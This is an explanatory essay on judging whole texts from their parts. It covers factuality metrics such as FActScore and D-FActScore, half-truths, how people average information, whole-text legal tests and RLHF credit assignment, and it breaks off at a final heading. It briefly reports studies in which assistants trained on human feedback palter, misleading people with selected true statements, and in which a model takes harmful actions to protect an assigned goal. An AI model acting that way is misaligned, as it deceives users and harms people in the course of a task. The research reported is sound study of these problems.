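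Barrios and Barrios also looked at what models write when nobody asks them about safety. On 150 of the MSSBench pairs, two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B, gave the dangerous scene the higher risk score at least 92% of the time. Their ordinary answers hardly reflected this difference. Qwen3.5-2B included a warning for 55% of the dangerous scenes and 45% of the safe ones, and LFM2.5-VL-3B did so for about a quarter of each. When someone standing on the track asked about the trains, both models explained shutter speeds and neither mentioned the track. The same advice would have been good for someone standing above the rail yard.

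## Is a passage made of true statements a true passage?

The two small models' advice about photographing trains left out a danger, but every statement in it could still be true. Truth seems the easiest quality to score piece by piece, because a statement like "Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII" is true wherever it appears, while cheerfulness can improve one reply and spoil another. So it seems that a passage must be true if every statement in it is true.

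### FActScore

Automatic fact-checkers for long texts typically rely on this idea. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, introduced a widely used version. A language model cuts a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each state one piece of information. (Some of them are false, so "claims" is a better name.) A person or another model then decides whether a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, supports each claim. The score for a response R is the share that passes:

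FActScore(R) = (number of claims in R that the source supports) / (number of claims in R)

Sentences would have been too coarse a unit, since 40% of those in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. When people checked biographies by three systems of the time, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%.

The formula gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as an invented murder conviction. Because the score is an average, padding can also raise it. A text with 6 supported claims out of 10 scores 60%, and adding ten true but trivial claims raises that to 80%.

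Checking claims one at a time also treats them as independent, but Min and colleagues' annotators found that they often aren't. Suppose a model invents a novel, attributes it to a real author and describes the plot in five claims. The annotators labelled such dependent details "irrelevant", and the formula counts an irrelevant claim the same as an unsupported one, so this one invention would lower the score six times.

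### Two men named Dick Hanley

Llama-13b-chat, an open model, wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the first belongs to a swimmer and the second to a man in American football. The biography's FActScore is 100%, even though it describes no real person. Which date needs correcting depends on which man the biography is about.

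Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, proposed a corrected measure, D-FActScore. It has three steps:

1. Group the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
2. Find the one Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
3. Check every claim in the group against that page only.

The score is again the share of claims that pass. To test it, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and gave models five Wikipedia passages that might describe different people. Human annotators then graded 100 biographies from each of three models:

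| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 |

The correction reverses the order of Llama and Tulu. Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate, but Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate. Chiang and Lee chose ambiguous names, and the models are old, so these figures don't show how often current models merge two people into one. But FActScore would give a merged biography the same undeserved 100% whichever model wrote it.

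D-FActScore is still an average of yes-or-no verdicts, but the verdict on "He died in 1970" now depends on the other claims in its group. Someone also has to read the whole paragraph to form the groups.

### True events in the wrong order

A text can also mislead about one person. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A version that puts her going out with John first makes it look as if Amy provoked the violence.

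Zheng and colleagues built 1,303 test cases from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story in the shuffled order. The researchers then measured how often a checker scored an accurate summary above a distorted one. FActScore did so 50.45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Reading the whole text at once was better but far from reliable. GPT-4o mini, the best of the models that Zheng and colleagues tried as whole-text judges, reached 64.23%. Their own measure, DoveScore, uses the same model and reached 65.25%. It separates events from descriptions such as "Octopuses have three hearts", whose order doesn't matter:

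DoveScore = α × (share of events that are correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are correct)

Here α is the share of claims that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of pairs of correct events that are in the wrong order. Suppose a text has six events and four descriptions, all true, but 5 of the 15 pairs of events are in the wrong order. The text scores 100% on FActScore, but 0.6 × 1 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 80% on DoveScore. The order score is an interaction term because it depends on pairs of events rather than single events. When the shuffling was slightest, though, DoveScore got only 57.87%, while one whole-text judge got 59.24%.

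### Where the cuts fall

Even for ordinary errors, the score depends on how the checker divides the text. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) use the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. The sentence scores 50% if the checker splits it into four claims, one for his nationality and one for each occupation. If the checker instead splits it into "a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic", the score is 0%, because each part contains an error.

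Wanner and colleagues tested several methods of splitting text into claims on the same set of biographies of 500 people, written by 12 language models. Two earlier methods produced an average of 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography, while the team's own method produced 43.5. The average FActScore of the biographies ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on the method.

Most of that range comes from one method based on grammatical parsing, which turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". The other methods averaged between 33.0% and 35.3%, and the methods that produced the fewest and the most claims both averaged 33.0%. So the number of claims a passage is split into matters less on average than the Babbage example suggests. A bad method can still change a ranking. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT under FActScore's own method (55.9% to 52.2%) but lower under the parsing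 method (35.6% to 36.8%).

Wanner and colleagues based their method on Bertrand Russell's theory that all facts are built from atomic ones, each a property of a thing or a relation between things. Ludwig Wittgenstein later gave up a similar theory, partly because of colours. "This spot is red" and "This spot is blue" look like elementary statements, but they aren't independent, because the truth of one rules out the other. Wanner and colleagues avoid the problem by not requiring their claims to be independent. That is reasonable for a list of what a sentence states, but checking the claims separately can miss conflicts between them.

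### Too small to understand, too large to check

A claim can lose its meaning when a checker removes it from the text. Sometimes a name restores it. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a program that flags "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" and replaces "He" with "Albert Einstein". But a name isn't always enough. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. The text is about a Swedish footballer, but a checker who has only her name may accept evidence that doesn't support the claim about her.

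Adding more detail creates the opposite problem. If the claim also gives Jansson's date of birth and says that she played for Hammarby IF, the checker has to confirm both details as well as the medal, and a good source on the medal may mention neither. Gunjal and Durrett therefore recommend "molecular facts". A molecular fact has the same meaning alone as it had in the text (*decontextuality*), and among the wordings that achieve this, it is the one that the most documents would support (*minimality*).

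Gunjal and Durrett also measured what happens when too much context is added to a claim. In one case, "The album was released in 2018" became "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". They then had a model write evidence that confirmed the date without saying that the album was a compilation. The short claim passed and the longer one failed, so a reader of the results would wrongly suspect the date. A simple instruction to add context changed 13.4% of claims from supported to unsupported in this way, and a more restrictive instruction changed 3.9%. After checking these cases by hand, they estimated that the problem truly affected about 6% of claims on average. If such errors were independent, a reply with 15 claims would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one.

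*ElementCheck* (2026) reports that existing systems still split long texts into pieces that are too small or change the meaning of claims. It proposes matching the size of each piece to the complexity of the claim.

### Half-truths and missing facts

Min and colleagues give an example of an accurate but inadequate biography. It says that Mary I was Queen of England, that her father's annulment led to her exclusion from the succession, and that her half-brother became king. It never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. FActScore measures only *precision*, the share of a text's statements that are correct. It doesn't measure *recall*, the share of the facts a text should include that are actually in it.

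Some omissions also make the remaining statements misleading. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally leaves out details that would significantly change its meaning. Its example is a headline that electronic gadgets are mandatory for India's e-census, which omits that the government will provide them. Readers may therefore think they have to buy one.

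*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorted the omissions in samples of 500 English and 500 Chinese news articles into eight types, including missing background, comparisons and consequences. To find an omission, a checker needs something to compare the text with. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares news previews with the full stories, and *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that writes out the missing fact before judging whether an article is misinformation.

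AI systems can mislead in this way without being asked to. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback made assistants more prone to *paltering*, or misleading people with selected truths. Rewarding only precision would not discourage paltering, because the selected statements are true.

### Measures of recall

One simple way to measure recall is to pick a target number of facts, K, and divide the number of supported claims by K, up to a maximum of 1. A text with 20 supported claims out of 25 has a precision of 0.8. If K is 40, its recall is 0.5, and the harmonic mean of the two, called F1@K, is about 0.62. But any true claim counts towards the target, so adding twenty true details about Mary I's clothes would bring the recall to 1 without explaining how she became queen.

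Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, instead draw up a list of facts from documents about the question. A model rates each fact's relevance and its importance to the topic, and the two ratings give it a weight:

weighted recall = (total weight of the facts that the response covers) / (total weight of all the facts on the list)

Suppose the list for Mary I has three facts with weight 0.5 and a fourth, how she became queen, with weight 1. A biography that omits only the fourth has an unweighted recall of 75% but a weighted recall of 60%.

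Without weights, all six models that Jafari and colleagues tested had lower recall than precision on biographies. On a broader set of questions, three of the six had higher recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest answers to those questions and had the highest recall, 44.4%, but also the lowest precision, 28.6%.

Weighted recall can detect that the Mary I biography is incomplete, but it doesn't fully capture half-truths, because each fact's weight depends on the question and not on the rest of the answer. Suppose someone asks for an overview of the census. Leaving out that the government provides the gadgets is harmless if the answer never mentions gadgets, but misleading if it says they are mandatory. Weighted recall lowers the score by the same amount in both cases.

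### Linking claims to evidence

*FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) replaces separate checks with a network of probabilities. The network links each claim to passages that support or contradict it, and links those passages to one another. In one example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, so the claim has a 32% chance of being true. When a third passage contradicts the second, the chance rises to 59%.

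FactReasoner identified supported claims with an F1 score of 0.83 out of 1 on biographies that people had already checked. FActScore scored 0.73 with the same Llama model. FactReasoner did better because it compared each claim with all the evidence, including passages retrieved for other claims. Adding links between passages did not change the score.

The network has no direct links between claims, and the final score is still the share of claims that are more likely true than false. The method therefore has no direct way to represent that "born in 1936" and "died in 1970" must be true of the same man.

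*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same network to edit responses. A model rewrites false claims using the evidence and removes claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. It repeats this until precision reaches a target or stops rising. Removing claims could turn an accurate text into a half-truth, for example if the program found no evidence that the government would provide the gadgets and deleted that sentence. The paper also measures recall and comprehensiveness, which could reveal such losses, but only precision determines when the editing stops.

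### Errors in a claim and errors between claims

An error is in a single claim if, once it is clear whom and what the claim is about, the claim is false whatever the rest of the text says. Wrong dates, invented prizes and false nationalities are examples, and a checker can find them one by one.

| Error | Can a checker find it in one claim? | What the checker has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date of birth | Yes | The claim, with the person identified |
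| False "because" | Only if the claim keeps both halves | The whole sentence |
| Two people merged | No | All the claims about the supposed person |
| True events in a misleading order | No | The events together |
| Half-truth | No | The whole text and an outside source |

Chiang and Lee illustrate the second row with a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, but the causal claim connecting them is false, and a program that splits the sentence at "because" discards that claim.

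When an error lies in how claims are related, a checker can sometimes add a claim that states the relationship and is false by itself. Examples are "The Dick Hanley born in 1936 is the one who died in 1970" and "Amy went out with John before Mike was violent." But the checker has to read the original claims together to write these sentences. For a half-truth, the added claim would have to be "This text leaves out nothing that would change its meaning", which nobody can check without reading the whole text.

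## Do people judge a whole text by adding up its parts?

A checker who has read every word must still decide how much each part should count. Reward models learn these weights from people's judgements of replies. If people average the good points of a reply, or give extra weight to its worst sentence, a model trained on their choices will tend to do the same. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people combine information, mostly using short descriptions of people, products and misdeeds.

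### Adding and averaging

In 1965 the psychologist Norman Anderson published an experiment in which students read two or four adjectives about a person and rated how likable that person was. Descriptions with two highly favourable and two mildly favourable adjectives got lower ratings than those with only two highly favourable ones. This is consistent with averaging, whereas adding would have produced higher ratings for the longer descriptions. But four highly favourable adjectives got a higher rating than two, which a plain mean can't explain.

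Anderson could explain both results by assuming that people start with an initial impression and average it with what they read:

impression = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + ... + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + ... + wₙ)

Here s₀ is the initial impression, s₁ to sₙ are the values of the pieces of information, and each w is a weight. The initial impression counts less as a person reads more. If every weight is 1 and the initial impression is 0, two adjectives worth 9 give 18/3 = 6, and four give 36/5 = 7.2. Two adjectives worth 9 and two worth 3 give only 24/5 = 4.8.

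Suppose a user asks how to keep bread fresh. Reply P gives two tips, worth 9 and 7. Reply Q gives the same two tips and two weaker ones, worth 3 and 1.

| Rule | Reply P | Reply Q | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 20 | Q |
| Mean | 8 | 5 | P |
| Mean with an initial impression of 0 | 5.3 | 4 | P |

Under either kind of mean, a tip improves the reply only if it is worth more than the average so far.

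The table doesn't show which reply is really better. Q contains everything in P, so a reader who has plenty of time and can recognize the good tips loses nothing by getting Q. But a reader who will try only one tip, chosen at random, is better off with P.

If all the replies have the same number of tips and every tip has the same weight, a sum and a mean rank them identically. Similarly, *Multiattribute judgment* (Birnbaum, 2021) points out that experiments can't distinguish adding from averaging if they always present the same attributes, so an experimenter has to sometimes leave some out.

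People can also switch between adding and averaging. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, participants judged economic status from sets of incomes. They gave the higher rating to the set with the higher total when the incomes belonged to one person or one family, but to the set with the higher mean when the incomes belonged to members of a group. Both rules are sensible, because a family can pool its money but a group of unrelated people usually doesn't.

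### A weak extra can spoil a strong offer

Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2011), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, tested whether people putting together an offer foresee how others will judge it. Twelve participants chose whether to offer an iPod and cover with or without a free song download. Eleven included the download because they wanted the package to look more valuable. Another 42 participants each saw one of the two packages and said what they would pay for it. The average was $242.19 without the download and $176.71 with it. A $65 gap over one song is implausibly large, and with so few participants and such varied answers, the true effect could be much smaller.

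A larger study of hotels found the same pattern. Students would pay $108.80 a night for a hotel that advertised a five-star pool, but only $92.45 if it also advertised a three-star restaurant. Of the students who played the hotel's owner, 72% advertised both, and they expected the restaurant to raise the price. Weaver and colleagues also found the effect with money. A scholarship of $1,750 scored 4.29 out of 7 for generosity, while the same scholarship with an extra $15 for textbooks scored 3.34.

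Some of these judgements are easier to defend than others. A mediocre restaurant may be a sign that the rest of the hotel is mediocre too. But nobody is worse off for receiving an extra $15, so a recipient who wants to know what the scholarship is worth should add the $15 to the rest of the money.

In a later experiment with the scholarship, Weaver and colleagues told some participants to memorize each component and others to form a general impression. Both givers and recipients judged more as if they were adding when told to memorize, and more as if they were averaging when told to form an impression. A developer's instructions to raters may therefore affect whether they add or average.

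Adding weaker arguments can make a message less persuasive in the same way. *Top 10 reasons* reports that messages with only highly persuasive reasons convinced people more than messages that also included mildly persuasive ones. People writing such messages tended to include the weaker reasons.

### Judging one reply or comparing two

In *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998), some people judged one option alone and others judged two side by side. The table gives the average price students would pay.

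| Option | Judged alone | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 40 pieces of dinnerware, 31 of them intact | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| 24 pieces of dinnerware, all intact | $32.69 | $29.70 |

The larger set of dinnerware contains everything in the smaller one plus seven more intact pieces. Averaging could explain why students valued it less than the smaller set when they saw only one of the two, but it can't easily explain the ice cream result, because ice cream has no strong and weak parts. Hsee explains both results by proposing that people who see one option rely on whatever is easy to judge without a comparison, such as whether a cup is overflowing or a plate is broken. Most people would find it hard to judge whether 8 oz is a lot of ice cream until they saw 7 oz beside it.

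Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, conclude that people average when they judge one option and add when they compare two. Even experts did this. When law professors assessed a single candidate for a faculty job, publications in middling journals lowered their opinion of someone who had also published in a better one, but the same publications helped when the professors compared candidates side by side.

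Reward models usually learn from comparisons, while a user normally reads a single reply. If people judge AI replies as they judge job candidates, raters who compare P and Q may prefer Q, with its four bread tips, even though a user who saw only P would be happier than one who saw only Q. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes pairs of AI responses in which the one that was rated higher separately lost the direct comparison. In one case, people who compared the two called the loser "a bit unnatural", whereas people who rated each response separately mostly explained what was good about it.

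Hsee thinks neither comparing options nor rating them separately is always more valid. A comparison is more likely to identify the objectively better option, but separate ratings often better predict how much people will enjoy what they get. He imagines a critic who reads two versions of a novel and recommends the one that readers would have liked less, since they will see only one. Finding the objectively better reply clearly matters more when the reply is about drug doses, but a developer might reasonably care more about enjoyment when it is a bedtime story.

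### Minor harms and serious ones

Adding a weak harm can also make a strong one seem less serious. In another study by Weaver and colleagues, students rated a $750 fine for littering as more severe than the same fine plus two hours of community service.

Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, tested this with real advertisements. They played an advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta to 804 Americans. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and half heard a version without the three seconds that mentioned three minor side effects. Those who heard the full version rated the drug's side effects as less severe overall. They also remembered more of the major side effects, so they hadn't stopped listening.

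Across this and five similar comparisons, with 2,855 people, the average effect was small, at 0.285 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw only the major side effects would give a higher severity rating than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time. The effect disappeared when the researchers printed the major side effects in large, bold red type.

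Averaging is a mistake here, because a drug that can cause a stroke and a dry mouth is at least as harmful as one that can cause only a stroke. A grader who averages harm scores across sentences makes the same mistake and rates a reply with one lethal instruction as safer if it also contains nine slightly harmful ones.

In the original experiments on the *dilution effect*, irrelevant facts about a person made predictions about that person less extreme. Psychologists disagree about the cause. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the irrelevant facts made the person seem a poorer example of a category. Irrelevant facts that fitted the category could remove or reverse the effect. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* also challenges the view that people combine evidence badly.

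Averaging doesn't quite describe how people judge bad behaviour either. In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) asked students how wrong it would be to do two things, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's dog. Their ratings failed the swap test for both adding and averaging, because replacing one act with a milder one made less difference when the other act was very bad. This was true for 85 of the 100 students in the first experiment. The pattern remained in the group's ratings when Birnbaum removed the two worst acts, so the upper limit of the scale wasn't the only cause.

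His later study of vaccines gives a formula for this. In late 2020, 104 students judged whether they would take hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in price, risk and effectiveness. Their answers fitted a weighted average with one correction:

judgement = weighted average − 0.21 × (highest value − lowest value)

In effect, 21% of the total weight shifts from the best attribute to the worst. Effectiveness had a weight of 0.38 when it was the middle attribute, 0.59 when it was the worst and 0.17 when it was the best.

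This is compatible with dilution. Suppose one side effect has a value of −9 and another −1, with equal weights. Their average is −5, and the correction lowers it to about −6.7, which is still better than the −9 for the serious side effect alone.

### How well does a sum predict judgements?

In Birnbaum's 1972 experiments, an additive formula still correlated with the ratings at about 0.94 and 0.95. He warned against reading much into this, because almost any formula that gives worse acts worse ratings would correlate highly. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier research in which additive formulas fitted human judgements well and interactions usually explained only a small part of the variation. So, as with toxicity ratings made without context, a sum may be good enough for most replies but fail on a few.

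Language models' choices can also be largely additive. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) presented Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 252 dilemmas in which it had to do something harmful or give up a goal. A formula that added the goal's importance and subtracted the harm's severity explained 55.8% of the variation in the model's preferences on dilemmas not used to fit the formula. An interaction term raised this only to 59.2%. Giving each goal and each harm its own fixed effect raised it to 81.0%, so most of what the first formula missed was additive too. These results concern one model and pairs of short descriptions.

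### Marking essays

Teachers have long had to choose between giving an essay one mark for its overall impression (*holistic* marking) and scoring criteria such as organization and grammar separately (*analytic* marking). *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reproduces a set of holistic instructions. Markers score each essay from 1 to 6 based on their impression, usually after a single reading. The instructions list typical features for each score, but they include a warning that no list can describe every essay, and markers are told to rely heavily on sample essays chosen by experts.

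*Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) reviews research in which the two methods agree substantially and don't differ significantly in objectivity, though analytic marking tends to be more rigorous and less prone to errors of judgement. The evidence is thin, particularly for German school essays, and the studies cover different ages and kinds of text.

Analytic markers score an essay on criteria, not paragraph by paragraph, so this agreement doesn't show that an essay's quality is the sum of its paragraphs' quality. A strong overall impression may also affect the score on every criterion. And the criteria come from people who already know what good essays tend to have in common.

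*ICLE++* (2026) tested whether scores for separate traits help a program predict an essay's holistic mark. Trait scores from human markers helped a great deal. When the program predicted the trait scores itself, the results were mixed for essays on familiar topics and slightly better for essays on new ones. The traits are therefore informative, but adding up their scores helps less when those scores are unreliable.

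### Summed reward or regret?

Many AI systems learn from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour, such as a simulated robot's movements. Researchers usually assume that each step earns a reward and that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) compared this assumption with a model based on *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

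Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2. After the first, the robot needs three more steps, which brings its total to −5, the best possible. After the second it needs seven more, which brings its total to −9, so the regret is 4. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), gives an example with these values. If people judged the clips by summed reward, they would be indifferent between them, but most of us would surely prefer the first.

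Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's actual preferences better than summed reward did. They also recommend that people use regret as their standard, and suggest that training or a better interface could encourage raters to do so.

Regret is still a sum, because it adds up how far each step falls short of the best available step. But each step's contribution depends on its context, since a step to the left falls short only if the goal is to the right. The experiment tested movement in a simple game, so it is only indirect evidence about text. Raters comparing two unfinished proofs might similarly prefer the one closer to a solution, even if both contain the same number of correct lines.

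### Legal tests for whole texts

Courts and government agencies have to decide how a text should be read, even if many people read it differently. In several areas of law, they have refused to judge a text by isolated passages.

In the English case of *R v Hicklin* (1868), the court considered part of a pamphlet attacking Catholic confession obscene. Chief Justice Cockburn asked whether it tended to "deprave and corrupt" people open to immoral influences. Some American courts adopted this test and let prosecutors rely on individual passages. In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court rejected that approach because it could condemn serious works about sex. It asked instead whether the dominant theme of the material "taken as a whole" appealed to the average person's prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.

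*Miller v. California* (1973) set out a three-part test for obscenity. A work is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to prurient interest and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. It must also depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, but the Court didn't attach the words "taken as a whole" to that requirement. A publisher also can't rescue an obscene book by adding something respectable. The Court repeated an earlier remark that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf would not be enough. If the test simply added up a book's parts, enough respectable material would eventually outweigh the obscene material.

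English law also had to decide what counts as a whole. Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, if an article consists of distinct items, one obscene item makes the article obscene. In *R v Anderson* (1971), an appeal by the editors of the magazine *Oz*, the Court of Appeal held that a jury should consider a novel as a whole but a magazine item by item. That is reasonable if magazine readers pick out separate pieces. An AI reply that contains a story and a recipe could be judged as a whole or item by item.

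In the defamation case *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* sued over a newspaper article that showed their faces on the bodies of people in pornographic poses, under a suggestive headline. The article explained that a computer game had used their faces without permission. The actors accepted that the article as a whole didn't defame them, but argued that many readers would see only the headline and pictures. The House of Lords rejected the claim. It judged the article by what an ordinary, reasonable reader would understand from all of it, although it knew that some people would read less. Lord Nicholls warned that an explanation hidden further down or on a later page might not protect a newspaper.

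Advertising law depends more on what people actually understand. In *Donaldson v. Read Magazine* (1948), the US Supreme Court observed that an advertisement can be completely misleading even if every sentence in it is literally true. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, considers the *net impression* of the entire advertisement, and its 1983 policy statement on deception allows evidence from consumer surveys. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had posted cheques, usually for $3.50, to businesses and individuals. Under the small print on the back, anyone who cashed the cheque agreed to pay monthly for internet access. About 225,000 recipients received bills, but fewer than 1% of them ever logged on. The appeal court held that the mailing was deceptive despite the truthful small print.

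Secrecy rules come closest to the interaction formula. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for secrecy and that the individual items don't already reveal. For example, a base's order for cold-weather clothing, a notice cancelling leave and a ferry booking might each be harmless to publish alone, so an official who reviewed them one at a time would release them all. But together they could show where and when soldiers are about to move.

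## Can the reward for a whole response be divided among its segments?

A reward model usually gives one score to a finished reply. Training needs more detail than that, because a language model writes a reply one token at a time and training makes each token more or less likely in its context. A low score on a 400-token reply may be due to one wrong date or to the plan of the whole answer. *Credit assignment* means dividing the score among the segments that produced it.

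The simplest method treats every token alike. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes several replies to the same request, and a program compares each reply's score with the group's average. If a reply scores 7 and the average is 5, every token in it becomes more likely, including those that state a wrong date. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a model-written database query that selects the wrong column but meets enough other requirements that training reinforces all of it.

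Equal credit can still work. Over thousands of replies, those with wrong dates score lower on average than those without, so the model gradually learns to avoid wrong dates. But this signal is noisy, and it gets noisier as replies get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, reviews 56 core methods meant to improve on equal credit. Some score each segment directly, and others divide up a score for the whole reply.

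### Scoring the segments directly

Wu and colleagues had people mark the errors in answers to factual questions, then trained models to find similar errors. They used these models to train a language model. The relevance model gave each sub-sentence +1 if it found no error and −1 if it did, multiplied by 0.3. Annotators took about six minutes per question to mark errors, the same as to compare whole answers, and they agreed with one another more often when marking errors.

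The same annotators then compared the resulting answers with those of a model trained on overall preferences. They rated the answers from segment-level training better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in the rest. This modest lead may not come from locating the errors, because the two models were trained on different judgements, and the judgements about specific faults were easier to predict. The model that scored completeness picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time, while the one trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time.

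Even these direct scores depend on context. Annotators marked repetition as one of the faults, and a sentence is repetitive only because of another sentence.

### Dividing one score

Wu and colleagues' experiment on toxic language, which used prefix differences as sentence rewards, better isolates the effect of where the reward is given. These rewards add up to the reward for the whole reply, apart from a constant, so both kinds of training used the same standard for a good reply and differed only in where the reward arrived. The researchers sampled four short continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. The average of these scores was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training on whole-text scores and 0.081 after training on sentence rewards.

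*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values instead of prefix differences. It calculates them by blanking out some segments and having the reward model score the rest. An exact calculation for 20 segments would need more than a million scores, so the method groups neighbouring segments and considers far fewer combinations. In one example, a model completes a film review by calling some scenes disturbing but the story "powerful and moving". The word "moving" gets a credit of 4.0, "powerful" gets 2.2 and "disturbing" gets −0.5. An older method, which divides the score according to the reward model's attention to each token, can't give negative credits, and in this example it gives much of the credit to the final full stop.

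The Shapley credits are only as reliable as the reward model's scores for incomplete replies. A reward model is trained on complete replies, so its score for one with missing segments may mean little. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit scorers that check only a final answer, as in mathematics.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, avoid incomplete texts. They think people judge replies by sentences or ideas, so they divide the score among sentences before dividing it among tokens:

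1. They replace one sentence at a time with alternatives, keep the rest of the reply, and record how the score for the whole reply changes.
2. From these changes they estimate how strongly, and in what direction, a change in the sentence's meaning would move the score.
3. The sentences "bargain" over the total under a rule based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. The rule maximizes the product of the sentences' utilities, which discourages leaving any sentence with almost nothing.
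4. A small neural network divides each sentence's credit among its tokens.

If R is the score for the reply and uᵢ is the utility that sentence i gets from the bargaining, then

credit of sentence i = R × uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + ... + uₙ)

If a reply scores 6 and its three sentences have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, their credits are also 1, 2 and 3. The utilities are always positive, so every sentence's credit has the same sign as the score for the whole reply. A harmful sentence in a good reply therefore gets positive credit, possibly a lot of it, because a utility measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the sentence, whether or not the sentence helps. The method can change how strongly training reinforces each sentence of a reply, but it can't reinforce one sentence and discourage another.

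It still worked fairly well. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the resulting replies about 53% of the time and replies from ordinary training 36.5% of the time. The lead over Cao and colleagues' method was smaller, at about 48% to 43%.

Yin and colleagues' reward model learns its segment scores from people's choices between whole replies. It doesn't have to score altered versions of each reply, but its training data doesn't show which segment caused a choice.

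### The implicit reward in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains a language model directly on pairs of replies, one of which people preferred, and widens the gap in probability between them relative to a frozen copy of the model. The trained model then contains an implicit reward for each token:

credit of a token = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the frozen copy)

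Here β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the copy. With β at 0.1, a token that training has made twice as likely gets a credit of 0.07, and one that it has made half as likely gets −0.07. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns a product into a sum. The implicit reward for a reply is therefore a sum over its tokens, regardless of what people prefer. But each token's credit, like its probability, depends on the request and all the earlier tokens.

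Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, tested whether these credits can locate mistakes. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer of 38 thousand and changed it to describe a management job at 250 thousand. The credits picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere, even though the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. The example was hand-picked, however, and *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a less encouraging one, in which DPO gave lower credits to several wrong tokens but nearly uniform credits overall.

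Rafailov and colleagues also show that many different sets of token credits imply the same preferences between replies. We can add any amount to the credit at one point and subtract the same amount later without changing the total. For the grapefruit reply, credits of 2 and −5 could become 7 and −10. We can't tell from people's choices between whole replies which division is right, so a developer has to choose one on other grounds.

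The credits also change during training. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) used them to set how much each token counts, and compared the top fifth of tokens early in training with the top fifth at the end. Only 33.6% overlapped, where about 20% would by chance.

### Forecasting the final score

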